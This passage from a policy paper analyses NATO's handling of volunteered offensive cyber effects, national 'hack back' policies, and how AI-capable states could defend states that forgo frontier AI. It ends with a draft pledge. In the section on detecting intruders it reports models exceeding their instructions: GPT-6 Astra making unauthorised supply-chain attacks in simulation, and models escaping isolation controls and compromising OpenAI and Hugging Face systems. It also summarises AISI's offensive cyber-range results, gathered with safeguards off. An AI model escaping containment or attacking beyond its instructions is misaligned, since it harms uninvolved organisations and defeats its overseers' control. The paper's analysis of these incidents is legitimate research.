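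*Operationalizing Cyber in Multi-domain Operations* (Shives, Stegner and colleagues, 2026) describes another training event, a course on NATO operations in which students planned how to deny an enemy the use of the sea near a fictional city. Without a set method for including cyber effects, the students often left them out or scheduled them too late to be useful. Shives and colleagues blame this mainly on structure and timing, noting that NATO plans cyber operations alongside its main targeting process rather than within it, partly because national governments keep authority over the tools.

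### National operations outside NATO

There is better evidence that members conduct offensive operations in their own names. In October 2025 the Dutch defence ministry presented a new Defence Cyber Strategy. According to Marija Golubeva, a former Latvian interior minister writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the ministry promised to eliminate hacker groups before they could attack the Netherlands or its allies. The ministry also said it was already "infiltrating the systems of hacker groups" to counter hostile activity by Russia and China.

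An operation of this kind might protect Estonia or Poland as well as the Netherlands, but it would not be a SCEPVA contribution unless it served a NATO operation at NATO's request. An outsider who learned of the damage to the hackers could not tell whether the operation was a SCEPVA contribution or purely national. The difference affects how cases are counted and who is responsible, since other allies might have had no say in a purely national operation.

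Golubeva also reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Cyber Command in early 2025 to halt all offensive operations and planning against Russia. The Pentagon publicly denied at the time that he had done so. A year later, Golubeva still described American cyber deterrence of Russia as absent in practice.

If Hegseth did give the order, the halt to planning may have mattered more to NATO than the halt to operations. A government can lift a ban on operations in a day, but its operators may need months to regain access to a network they have stopped working on. SCEPVA would not have required the United States to tell its allies that it could no longer produce an effect it might previously have offered.

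### New institutions, same national control

NATO has created or announced several cyber bodies and programmes since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The first was a "virtual rapid response cyber capability", which leaders approved in Madrid in June 2022 to help members under cyber attack. C4ISRNET reported that it is voluntary and relies on members' existing assets. The United States promised to contribute "robust national capabilities". The programme helps victims defend and repair their networks, so it did not affect who controls offensive tools.

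At the Vilnius summit in July 2023, NATO leaders endorsed a concept that gave cyber defence a larger part in the alliance's overall deterrence. They also launched the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, which appears to put the Madrid idea into practice. A member under attack can use it to request help from designated counterparts in other countries, according to CADE's *NATO allies strengthen cyber defenses against critical infrastructure threats*. Janes reported that the capability first featured in a larger exercise at Cyber Coalition 2025. That exercise had 1,300 participants from 29 allies and seven partner countries, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Cyber Coalition 2025* (2025) presents it as consistent with the alliance's defensive posture.

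According to Defence24's *Evolution of the cyber within NATO*, NATO leaders at Vilnius said that members were prepared to use their full range of capabilities against cyber threats, including through collective responses. A collective response could include volunteered effects. The concept gave NATO a broader reason to ask for them, but each ally remained free to refuse.

In 2024 leaders agreed to set up the NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre in Belgium. It is meant to bring together existing cyber units and warn commanders about threats to military networks and to civilian infrastructure that armies use, such as ports. Defence24 reports that it will not be operational before 2028, mainly because it needs so many staff.

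Some specialists hoped the new centre would do more. In *NATO and Cyber* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024), Suzanne Spaulding and Mark Montgomery noted that the centre was expected to give SACEUR a better view of cyberspace but not to coordinate operations. They accepted a modest start, but wanted the centre to start preparing immediately for joint planning by members and companies. They also urged it to avoid classifying information, because secrets do not last long and plans that depend on them are fragile. Owners of advanced cyber tools would find it hard to accept less secrecy, for the reasons Jensen gives, but it would suit the defensive information that makes up most of the centre's work.

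Crowther reports that members accepted firmer defensive duties in 2026, when they updated the 2016 Cyber Defence Pledge to require security assessments for critical infrastructure, notice of incidents within 24 hours and participation in joint exercises. The pledge contains no comparable duty to provide offensive effects. In Crowther's account of July 2026, national units still support NATO under national command.

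### Calls to strike back

European officials began to speak more openly about retaliation in late 2025. In November, Politico reported that governments were discussing joint offensive cyber operations against Russia. According to Lenta.ua's *NATO prepares tough response to Russia*, which retells a Financial Times article, diplomats from eastern Europe wanted NATO to stop merely reacting to Russian sabotage and start striking back. They thought this would be easiest in cyberspace, where many members already have the means. A Baltic diplomat complained that Russia's attacks cost Russia little and Europe a lot.

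Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, told the same newspaper that the alliance was considering whether to be "proactive instead of reactive". He suggested that even a pre-emptive operation could count as defensive, according to Lachter's (2025) Fox News report, *NATO considers 'more aggressive' response to Russia's hybrid threats*. That would be a very broad reading of "defensive", and under AJP-3.20 NATO still could not conduct the operation itself.

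In February 2026, Radmila Shekerinska, NATO's deputy secretary general, told a conference in Munich that the alliance "must impose costs" on those who attack it and must "be able to strike back". She argued that only faster and better coordinated responses would make Russia and China see such attacks as risky, according to The Record's *NATO must impose costs on Russia, China over cyber and hybrid attacks*. She did not announce a new obligation for members. Three months later, another senior official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said there was an "ongoing discussion" within NATO about adjusting its posture. He added that there were various ways to impose costs. These could include sanctions and public accusations as well as hacking.

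Several governments were already changing their own rules. Golubeva reports that Germany was preparing to let its security agencies "hack back" in response to attacks on German infrastructure, possibly even physical ones. Finland had included countermeasures in its 2024 cyber strategy and stepped up work on them in 2025. Poland created a legal route in 2026 for passing serious incidents from civilian cyber agencies to the defence ministry.

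Such changes could make SCEPVA more useful, because more states would have trained operators and domestic laws that let them act. They could also make it less important, because a government that can respond to a Russian attack within hours on its own authority has little reason to wait for 32 members to approve a NATO operation.

### Ankara and the July 2026 statement

NATO leaders met in Ankara in July 2026, after months of this debate, but announced no decision there on offensive cyber operations. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) mentions "space and cyber assets" only as a complement to nuclear, conventional and missile defence forces. It also describes NATO as adopting powerful AI models, but does not connect them to cyber attack.

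Five days later, on 13 July, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) condemned Russia's cyber activities against allies and partners. In the full text, which SeaWaves reproduced, the Council says it has improved NATO's cyber posture by "strengthening our framework to integrate cyber effects" into its "operations, missions and activities". The European Union imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence officers, hackers and companies the same day, as Valente Rasquinho (2026) reported in *NATO'dan Rusya'nın siber faaliyetlerine kınama* for the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

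This appears to be the most significant public change to SCEPVA since 2018, but NATO has not published the strengthened framework. In 2018 leaders spoke of integrating effects into "operations and missions", and the Council has now added "activities". NATO uses this word for some peacetime deployments, such as patrols that protect undersea cables in the Baltic Sea, so members may have agreed to allow volunteered effects in more situations. But "operations, missions and activities" is also a stock phrase in NATO documents, and the drafters may have meant nothing new by it.

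The Council also left out the words "sovereign" and "voluntarily", which leaders had used in 2018. Members probably did not give up national control. All 32 would have had to agree, including the states with the most valuable tools, and each government would probably have had to explain such a large change at home. A faster procedure for requests or earlier contact between planners and allies would fit the Council's wording equally well and be much easier to agree on.

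### Proposals for a firmer commitment

Emily Otto, a former military cyber specialist, wants NATO to make participation compulsory. In a 2025 article for CEPA, she argues that a few members, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, do the offensive work while most others free ride. She attributes this mainly to political reluctance and thinks even small states could contribute. She also says that because attacks happen daily, allies should disrupt hackers' servers continuously without waiting for a war.

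Otto's diagnosis partly fits the record, since fewer than a third of members were known to have made offers by 2019. Her account of the Netherlands as purely reactive was soon out of date, because the Dutch announced their pre-emptive strategy at about the time she was writing. This suggests some governments will take on more of the burden without a NATO rule. NATO would also find such a rule hard to enforce. Defence24 describes many national cyber forces as underfunded and limited to protecting their own military networks, and an unwilling government could always say it had no access to the target.

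Continuous operations would create a further difficulty because Otto wants allies to act in what other governments regard as peacetime, when there may be no approved NATO operation to support. Either the Council would have to approve a standing operation against Russian hackers, or allies would have to keep acting nationally.

Golubeva and a second CSIS paper propose smaller groups to avoid the need for unanimity. Golubeva suggests a European "switchboard and command room" where willing states would register threats, agree on responses and launch attacks. Stronger states would have a reason to join, because fresh data about attacks on their neighbours would help them protect their own networks. She wants Russia to expect that a blackout in Warsaw will soon lead to one in Kaliningrad or St Petersburg.

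The threat is simple to understand, but carrying it out could be unlawful. Countermeasures must not be used to punish, and international lawyers generally hold that they must not involve force. Cutting off power to a large city in winter could kill people, so the participants would probably need to show that Russia had committed an armed attack and that the blackout struck a military objective.

CSIS's *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence* (2026) proposes a European Cyber Operations Group, a coalition that might operate under the European Intervention Initiative, an existing framework for military cooperation outside the EU and NATO. The level of participation would vary with the mission. The group would carry out strategic cyber operations in wartime and practise "compellence" in peacetime, which means pressing an adversary to stop something it is already doing, rather than deterring it from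 starting. CSIS argues that neither NATO nor the EU is built for both tasks and that Europe relies too heavily on American capabilities.

CSIS supports its case for urgency with figures on Russian hybrid attacks, which include sabotage, assassination attempts and electronic interference. Researchers counted 219 suspected incidents in Europe between 2014 and 2025, almost half of them in 2024. The figures show that existing policy has not stopped Russia, but not that cyber retaliation would, and Otto herself argues that deterrence does not work in cyberspace. If a group of states wanted to call its peacetime operations countermeasures, any participant that had not itself been injured would also have to rely on a disputed right to take countermeasures on another state's behalf.

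Shives and colleagues propose a narrower reform that leaves membership and authority unchanged. Planners would prepare a "cyber strike package" specifying each target, the access required, the intended effect, the time window and a way to measure success. They would allow for preparation time from the start. Shives and colleagues report that cyber effects fitted the rest of the plan better when students used this method.

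They argue that the method suits allies with secrets, because planners focus on the effect and do not need to see how the ally produces it. But one of the five elements is the method and level of access, which is what an ally most wants to hide. The ally could withhold that element and tell NATO only how many weeks it needs. That would still help a commander, although it might reveal whether the ally was already inside the target's network.

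| Arrangement | Who would contribute | When preparation would begin | Who could authorise an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCEPVA as publicly described | Allies that volunteer | Each ally decides | The offering ally, normally within an operation approved by the Council |
| Otto's proposal for CEPA | All members | Before a crisis, as part of continuous operations | Not specified |
| Golubeva's proposal for CEPA | Willing European states | When shared data reveal a threat, or earlier | The participating states, in a joint command room |
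| European Cyber Operations Group, proposed by CSIS | A small group of European states | In peacetime, after joint investment in tools and staff | Participating governments, in a structure that varies by mission |
| Cyber strike packages, proposed by Shives and colleagues | Allies that volunteer | At the start of NATO's planning | As under SCEPVA |

The smaller groups would probably act faster than NATO, and their members could more easily trust one another with sensitive information. But these groups would be less help to countries outside them. Golubeva expects many governments to hesitate to offer their capabilities to allies they distrust, and gives Viktor Orbán's Hungary as an example. The states most able to help a distrusted or weak NATO member might therefore have committed their best operators elsewhere.

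### The case for restraint

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies that have pledged to protect customers everywhere, began a series of articles in October 2026 on governments' growing use of offensive operations. Tan (2026), in *Going on the Offensive*, accepts that such operations can impose consequences on attackers, but warns that they can harm bystanders, cause escalation and give governments a reason to keep software flaws secret. The companies have a commercial interest in this position, because foreign customers may avoid a supplier they associate with another country's hackers. But the dangers are real, as the spread of NotPetya showed in 2017.

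These warnings apply most strongly to the plans for early preparation. If allies want an effect ready on the first day of a war, their operators have to find a software flaw and leave it unrepaired for months or years. Hospitals and businesses in their own countries may use the same software. Under SCEPVA each government weighs this risk for itself. A compulsory system would push more governments to stockpile flaws, and nobody could assess the total risk because governments would hide their flaws from one another.

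Continuous operations would raise the risk of escalation, because Russia would have more chances to misread an intruder's purpose and retaliate against a NATO member that had no part in the operation.

Supporters of a tougher policy reply that restraint also does harm, because Russia keeps attacking when nothing happens to it. Both sides can cite the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system. Shekerinska used it to argue for imposing consequences on attackers, since a successful attack would have cut off energy to important parts of Polish society. But the attack failed, and Golubeva notes that the lights stayed on in extreme cold. The case shows that good defences can work against a serious attack, but it does not guarantee that they will work again.

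Tan is particularly concerned about the role of private companies. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promised companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. An August memorandum from President Trump went further, setting up a programme that allows approved American companies to conduct surveillance and offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations under federal direction. The programme does not cover foreign armed forces, and Tan does not link it to NATO. But hackers who work for a hostile government sometimes also belong to criminal groups, so an American company acting against criminals could disrupt a Russian intelligence operation, perhaps through a server in an allied country whose government knew nothing about it.

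## What AI-capable states could offer and who controls it

An AI-capable state could help a restraining state by finding and repairing flaws in that state's systems, detecting and expelling intruders, warning of attacks and identifying the attackers, or striking the attackers' own systems. Allies volunteer strikes of this kind through SCEPVA, and the helper can carry them out without sharing its tools or secrets. A restraining state would probably need the defensive kinds of help more often, but some of them require it to let another state into its networks.

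### What has to cross the border

An AI-capable state can help in several ways. It can send results, such as a list of flaws with a repair for each. It can give supervised access, letting the restraining state's engineers use a model running abroad while the provider monitors them and can cut them off. It can lend computing power so that the restraining state can run a model it already has on more machines. Or it can hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer.

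A state that sends only results gives up almost no control, while one that sends the weights of a frontier model would give up nearly all of it. Sending the weights would also undermine the bargain, because the receiving state would then have the technology it had agreed to forgo. Sharing computing power raises a milder version of the same problem, since a state can often use the same chips to train a model as to run one.

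The entries below are inferences from what each task requires, not terms from an existing agreement.

| Help | Least that must cross the border | What the protected state must open up | Likeness to SCEPVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws | Results | Its own software and network designs, unless the software is public | Partial |
| Detecting and expelling intruders | Supervised access, or foreign operators | Live network records, and permission to act on them | Weak |
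| Warning | Results | Nothing | Close |
| Attribution | Results with some evidence | Records of the attack | Partial |
| Offensive effects | Nothing, since the effect occurs on the attacker's systems | Little beyond the request | Close |

### Finding and repairing flaws

Governments already use frontier models for this work. In a two-week trial, engineers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models search a test version of the institute's research platform for faulty settings. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

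OpenAI, the American company behind the GPT models, has worked on a larger scale. *Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks*, a summary of an OpenAI post, reports that the company's Codex Security tool has helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. OpenAI has also offered free scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. The 3,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those flaws people would have found anyway.

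Some of this help reaches a restraining state without any agreement, because its hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as everyone else's. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The restraining state only has to install the updates. It would need special help with software few others use, such as the controls of its power stations or its military networks.

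A repair has a great advantage over a volunteered cyber effect because the recipient can check it. The recipient's engineers can read and test the corrected code without knowing how the model found the flaw, whereas a NATO commander has to take an ally's word that a radar network will fail at 02:00.

To repair a ministry's private software, the AI-capable state has to see it, and so learns where the ministry is weak. Its intelligence service might ask for a few of the flaws to be left out of the report to the restraining state. The restraining state could not easily tell, because a list of 40 genuine flaws would look complete even if the model had found 43. Supervised access would let the restraining state's own engineers do the searching, but the provider could still see what they submitted.

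### Detecting and expelling intruders

An intruder may do damage within hours, so the helper, or a model it supplies, needs a continuous view of the network and permission to isolate computers or close accounts. NATO would class this work as defensive, since the network's owner has agreed to it. National control is harder to preserve here than in an offensive operation, because the AI-capable state would want to control its model, while the restraining state could reasonably insist on deciding which of its own machines to switch off.

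AI may also help defenders less than attackers for now. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if a model crashes a stranger's computer, while a hospital cannot risk a model misreading a log and disconnecting an intensive-care ward.

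Models sometimes exceed their instructions, too. A September 2026 notice from AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident outside simulation, in which the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

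A restraining state that let such a model into its networks would want to give it narrow permissions and keep its own way to stop it. Those precautions would slow the model, and speed is much of the reason to use one.

### Warning and attribution

A warning can be useful even when it omits nearly all the underlying details. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

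Foreign governments could still act on the warning because it came with a remedy. The US authorities urged everyone to move sooner to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own transitions up by several years, to the first half of 2027. Issuing the warning this way is close to SCEPVA's principle of sharing a result without the capability that produced it.

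But a government that receives only the result may struggle to judge how serious it is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compared two American notices issued on 2 December. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency (NSA) alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for emergency replacements for its systems would have struggled to reconcile the two. The companies' joint statement three days later did not name any affected algorithm.

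The warning also came late for anyone outside the discussions. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the companies had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Washington may have told close allies earlier, but a restraining state without close ties to it would have learned in December with everybody else.

Attribution requires more sharing. A state that wants to impose sanctions or take a countermeasure has to blame the right attacker, and other governments will ask how it knows. The AI-capable state would therefore need to release some evidence, and the victim would need to hand over records of the intrusion. AI could speed up the analysis but also make it harder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports tests in which one model used progress that another model had already made against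 the same target. In a real attack of this kind, investigators might recognize one intruder's methods and blame that intruder for what another did later.

### Striking the attacker

An AI-capable state could shut down an attacker's server on a restraining state's behalf while keeping its model, operators and methods to itself. The restraining state would not need to know that a model was involved. This arrangement is the nearest equivalent to SCEPVA and has the same drawbacks. The helper can refuse, the recipient cannot inspect the method, and the law on countermeasures for another state's benefit remains disputed. A model might, however, shorten the technical preparation, which takes weeks.

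### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is the best recent evidence of how far models have come in offensive work. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security firm SpecterOps helped and the NCSC reviewed the security design.

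AISI built a weak route into its earlier simulated networks for models to find, but not into this one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the purpose was to test whether models could discover and exploit a way in by themselves. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details. Its one goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no further help.

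GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 over 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 over 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

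In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The December results also support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

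Several features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this amounted to starting with a foothold inside the network. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

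Some of these limits may mean the results understate what AI can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

The low cost of testing is the most encouraging figure for a state that wants protection. If a friendly government can test a network for $168, it could test a thousand similar ones for about $168,000 in model use and tell the owners what it found. Real networks are larger, and each owner would still have to pay engineers to make the repairs. But at that price, an AI-capable state could probably afford to check a small country's hospitals and power companies regularly.

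The test provides much less evidence about the rest of a country's defence. The models did not repair anything, expel an intruder or work out who was attacking. Nobody was defending the network, so AISI could not learn whether a model would escape notice or whether a defending model would have caught it. The models also did not have to keep their access secret for weeks and then produce a precise effect at an agreed time, as an ally offering cyber effects for a NATO operation would. The result is stronger evidence of the danger to a restraining state than of anyone's ability to protect it. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) drew a similar lesson for organisations at home, arguing that progress in frontier models had changed the calculation of risk for all of them.

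### Who gets early access

Companies have begun to give selected defenders stronger models than they sell to the public. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it to thousands of users. The company vets applicants and gives them models, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuse fewer security requests.

In a plan published on 30 April, OpenAI promised to extend the programme to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. The examples were American federal, state and local bodies, including those that run public health systems and local infrastructure. Cyber Security News adds that financial institutions would have priority and that small hospitals, schools and water utilities would get help through trusted intermediaries. Allied democratic partners would join "over time". That phrase does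 not commit OpenAI to a date or guarantee any foreign government admission, and a restraining state that was neither an ally nor a democracy might not qualify.

OpenAI applied tighter limits to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI restricts the more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security users, through a programme called Daybreak, and continues to monitor them. This supervised access might give a restraining state's engineers real help, but a foreign company would be observing their work, and they could lose the service in the middle of a crisis.

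Britain has had a closer form of access. According to Constantin, AISI spent four days in mid-November testing GPT-6.2 Astra, shortly before OpenAI launched it. So a government can examine a foreign company's strongest public model without owning it. In return, OpenAI learns from the results of tests like Zero Energy, which AISI has the specialists to build. A small restraining state would have less to offer. The public also gained little time from the early access, since AISI published its findings two weeks after the model's release.

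The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, has proposed giving such relationships a political basis, with an allied system for assessing AI threats and building defences. It argued that the core group should consist of countries that were ready and able to contribute as well as willing. That would make the group more effective, but it could exclude the states that had given up the most.

### Companies and governments

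An ally offering cyber effects under SCEPVA uses its own officers and mostly its own tools, but an AI-capable state may need a company's cooperation. The company trains and runs the model, can change how it behaves, and employs the people who understand it best. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports using AI to defend critical infrastructure but requires governments to use it in ways that reinforce democratic accountability and human judgment, terms that leave a company room to refuse.

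The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how serious a disagreement between a government and an AI company can become. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

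If the American military regards a supplier's influence over its models as a danger, a foreign state has more reason to worry, because it would depend on both the supplier and the American government, and either could block its help. A government could reduce its dependence by keeping a copy of a model on its own computers, but the copy would soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol was less than five months old when it lost to Zero Energy, while its successors won every completed run.

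The cryptography discoveries show a more cooperative relationship between the companies and the government, though not a clear chain of command. VandeHei reports that at least Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

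In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause. They endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Washington evidently asked the companies for restraint in this case rather than ordering it.

The American government has stronger powers over what AI companies release, or at least uses them more forcefully. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei welcomes this as far-sighted but compares it to a secret system of regulation. The secrecy is a problem for a restraining state, which could not know which models the government had held back and therefore how much help it could request. NATO planners have much the same problem with their allies' cyber tools.

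New rules could also restrict purely defensive work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and limits on commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The limits would make attacks harder, but they might also prevent engineers in a restraining state from using American models to check their own government's encryption.

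### Jensen's five characteristics

Jensen's explanation of why allies hide their cyber tools dates from 2022, before AI models could do this kind of work, and the 2026 tests were not designed to examine it. Any conclusion about how AI changes the five characteristics is therefore an inference.

AI probably weakens the single-use problem, at least for states with the best models. Losing a way into a network matters less if a model can find another within a day or two for a few hundred dollars. Zero Energy gives this idea some support, because the Astra models did their own security research there instead of simply applying known techniques. The idea may not hold for the most difficult targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. It succeeded in 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite", so a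 flaw in an "Elite" target would still be worth saving.

Any flaw an ally saves will probably become useless sooner, because AI helps defenders find it too. At the rate of repair Horne described, a routine update may well remove a flaw that an operator is keeping for the first day of a war. Owners therefore have reason to use flaws quickly and to worry less about telling an ally about an ordinary one.

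AI-capable states still need secrecy, but for the models and methods that find flaws rather than for each flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their discoveries by tightening security around their most capable models. A stolen model could give a thief many ways into systems, rather than the one that a stolen exploit gives. The mathematical weaknesses are an exception, because a single one may affect every system that uses the same cryptography, and replacing that cryptography takes years. An AI-capable state would guard such a discovery at least as closely as the allies Jensen describes guard their best tools.

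For now, AI seems to make effects less certain. A model could in principle help by rehearsing an operation many times on a copy of the target. But targets change faster when their owners install hundreds of fixes at once, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a new source of error. If GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in a real operation, as it did in simulation, an ally that had promised to disable one server might also disrupt a supplier in a neutral country. Human operators make mistakes too, but a commander can at least question them about their plans.

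AI leaves the conflict between cyber attack and espionage largely unchanged. A state with many software flaws to choose from could use one for an attack and keep another for spying, but two allies using similar models may find the same flaws more often and so interfere with each other more often. Defensive help also conflicts with espionage, because when an AI-capable state repairs a flaw in common software, its own spies can no longer use that flaw against anyone. Its intelligence agencies might therefore resist a generous repair programme, much as American agencies resisted deleting Islamic State accounts they were watching.

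The danger that adversaries will reuse a tool is probably greater than when Jensen wrote. In September 2026 Martin reported record numbers of repairs with no comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with software originally designed for testing an organisation's own defences, often with cheap open models. The NCSC's evidence therefore covers the reuse of ordinary tools, not advanced ones, but a model that can repair and adapt its own tools could presumably do the same with malware recovered from an ally's operation.

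How long an AI-capable state could keep its lead is uncertain. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, were closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in 2025, when they had lagged by 6 to 10 months. It warned that they might not match the latest jumps as quickly. OpenAI said in its April plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated. If the gap stays short and its agreement allows it, a restraining state could run a published model on its own computers to search its software for flaws without showing that software to anyone. It would need outside help mainly against attackers with newer models, including any state whose best model was still secret.

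## Terms for a voluntary pledge to defend states that forgo frontier AI

Researchers who draft agreements to limit frontier AI have written much more about how to detect violations than about who would protect the states that comply. None appears to have proposed that AI-capable states pledge to defend a state in return for its restraint. Their proposals mainly offer compliant states advanced chips and promises not to attack them.

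### What existing proposals offer

One of the most detailed draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and track AI chips. They expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states, and suggest encouraging them to join with "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure". They do not explain in the main text who would provide the security or against what.

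Protection matters less in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's plan than in a one-sided bargain, because the United States and China would stop development too. But states could keep using existing models, so one with many chips and skilled operators could still attack one with few. The team also argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter rivals, in answer to the objection that countries will not give up a lead only to see others overtake them. That would protect members by holding outsiders back, rather than by promising to help a member under attack.

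*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is modelled on nuclear diplomacy. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The AI version, called a Secure Chips Agreement, would stop members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The reward for compliance would therefore be access to those chips. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

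Other work concerns promises not to attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes "sovereignty guarantees", in which a leading state uses controls built into its chips to show that its AI will not threaten others, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. "Restraint" here means holding back from using powerful AI, not from developing it.

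The Hoover Institution proposal for an allied defence agenda comes closer to mutual help. But its purpose is to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI, so it does not reward states for staying out of the field.

### A draft in six clauses

The six clauses below are an original illustration that no government or institute has proposed. They apply SCEPVA's central rule, that the helper keeps control, to the kinds of AI help an AI-capable state could give. The time limits are placeholders.

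> 1. A state that has accepted the agreed limits on frontier AI may ask any pledging state for help. A finding by the monitoring body that the state has broken those limits suspends this right, but an accusation alone does not.

Under SCEPVA a NATO commander makes the request, normally within an operation that all 32 members have accepted. Under the pledge the victim asks the helper directly, and no third country can block the request. That saves time, but the helper acts without the political cover of a North Atlantic Council decision. Without the second sentence of the clause, an attacker or a reluctant helper could easily get around the pledge by accusing the victim of secret AI research on the day of the attack.

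> 2. The state may ask for help when a cyber operation is disrupting, or is about to disrupt, its government, armed forces or essential services. It need not show that the attacker used AI or that the operation is an armed attack. To request action against the attacker's systems, it must also present evidence of who the attacker is.

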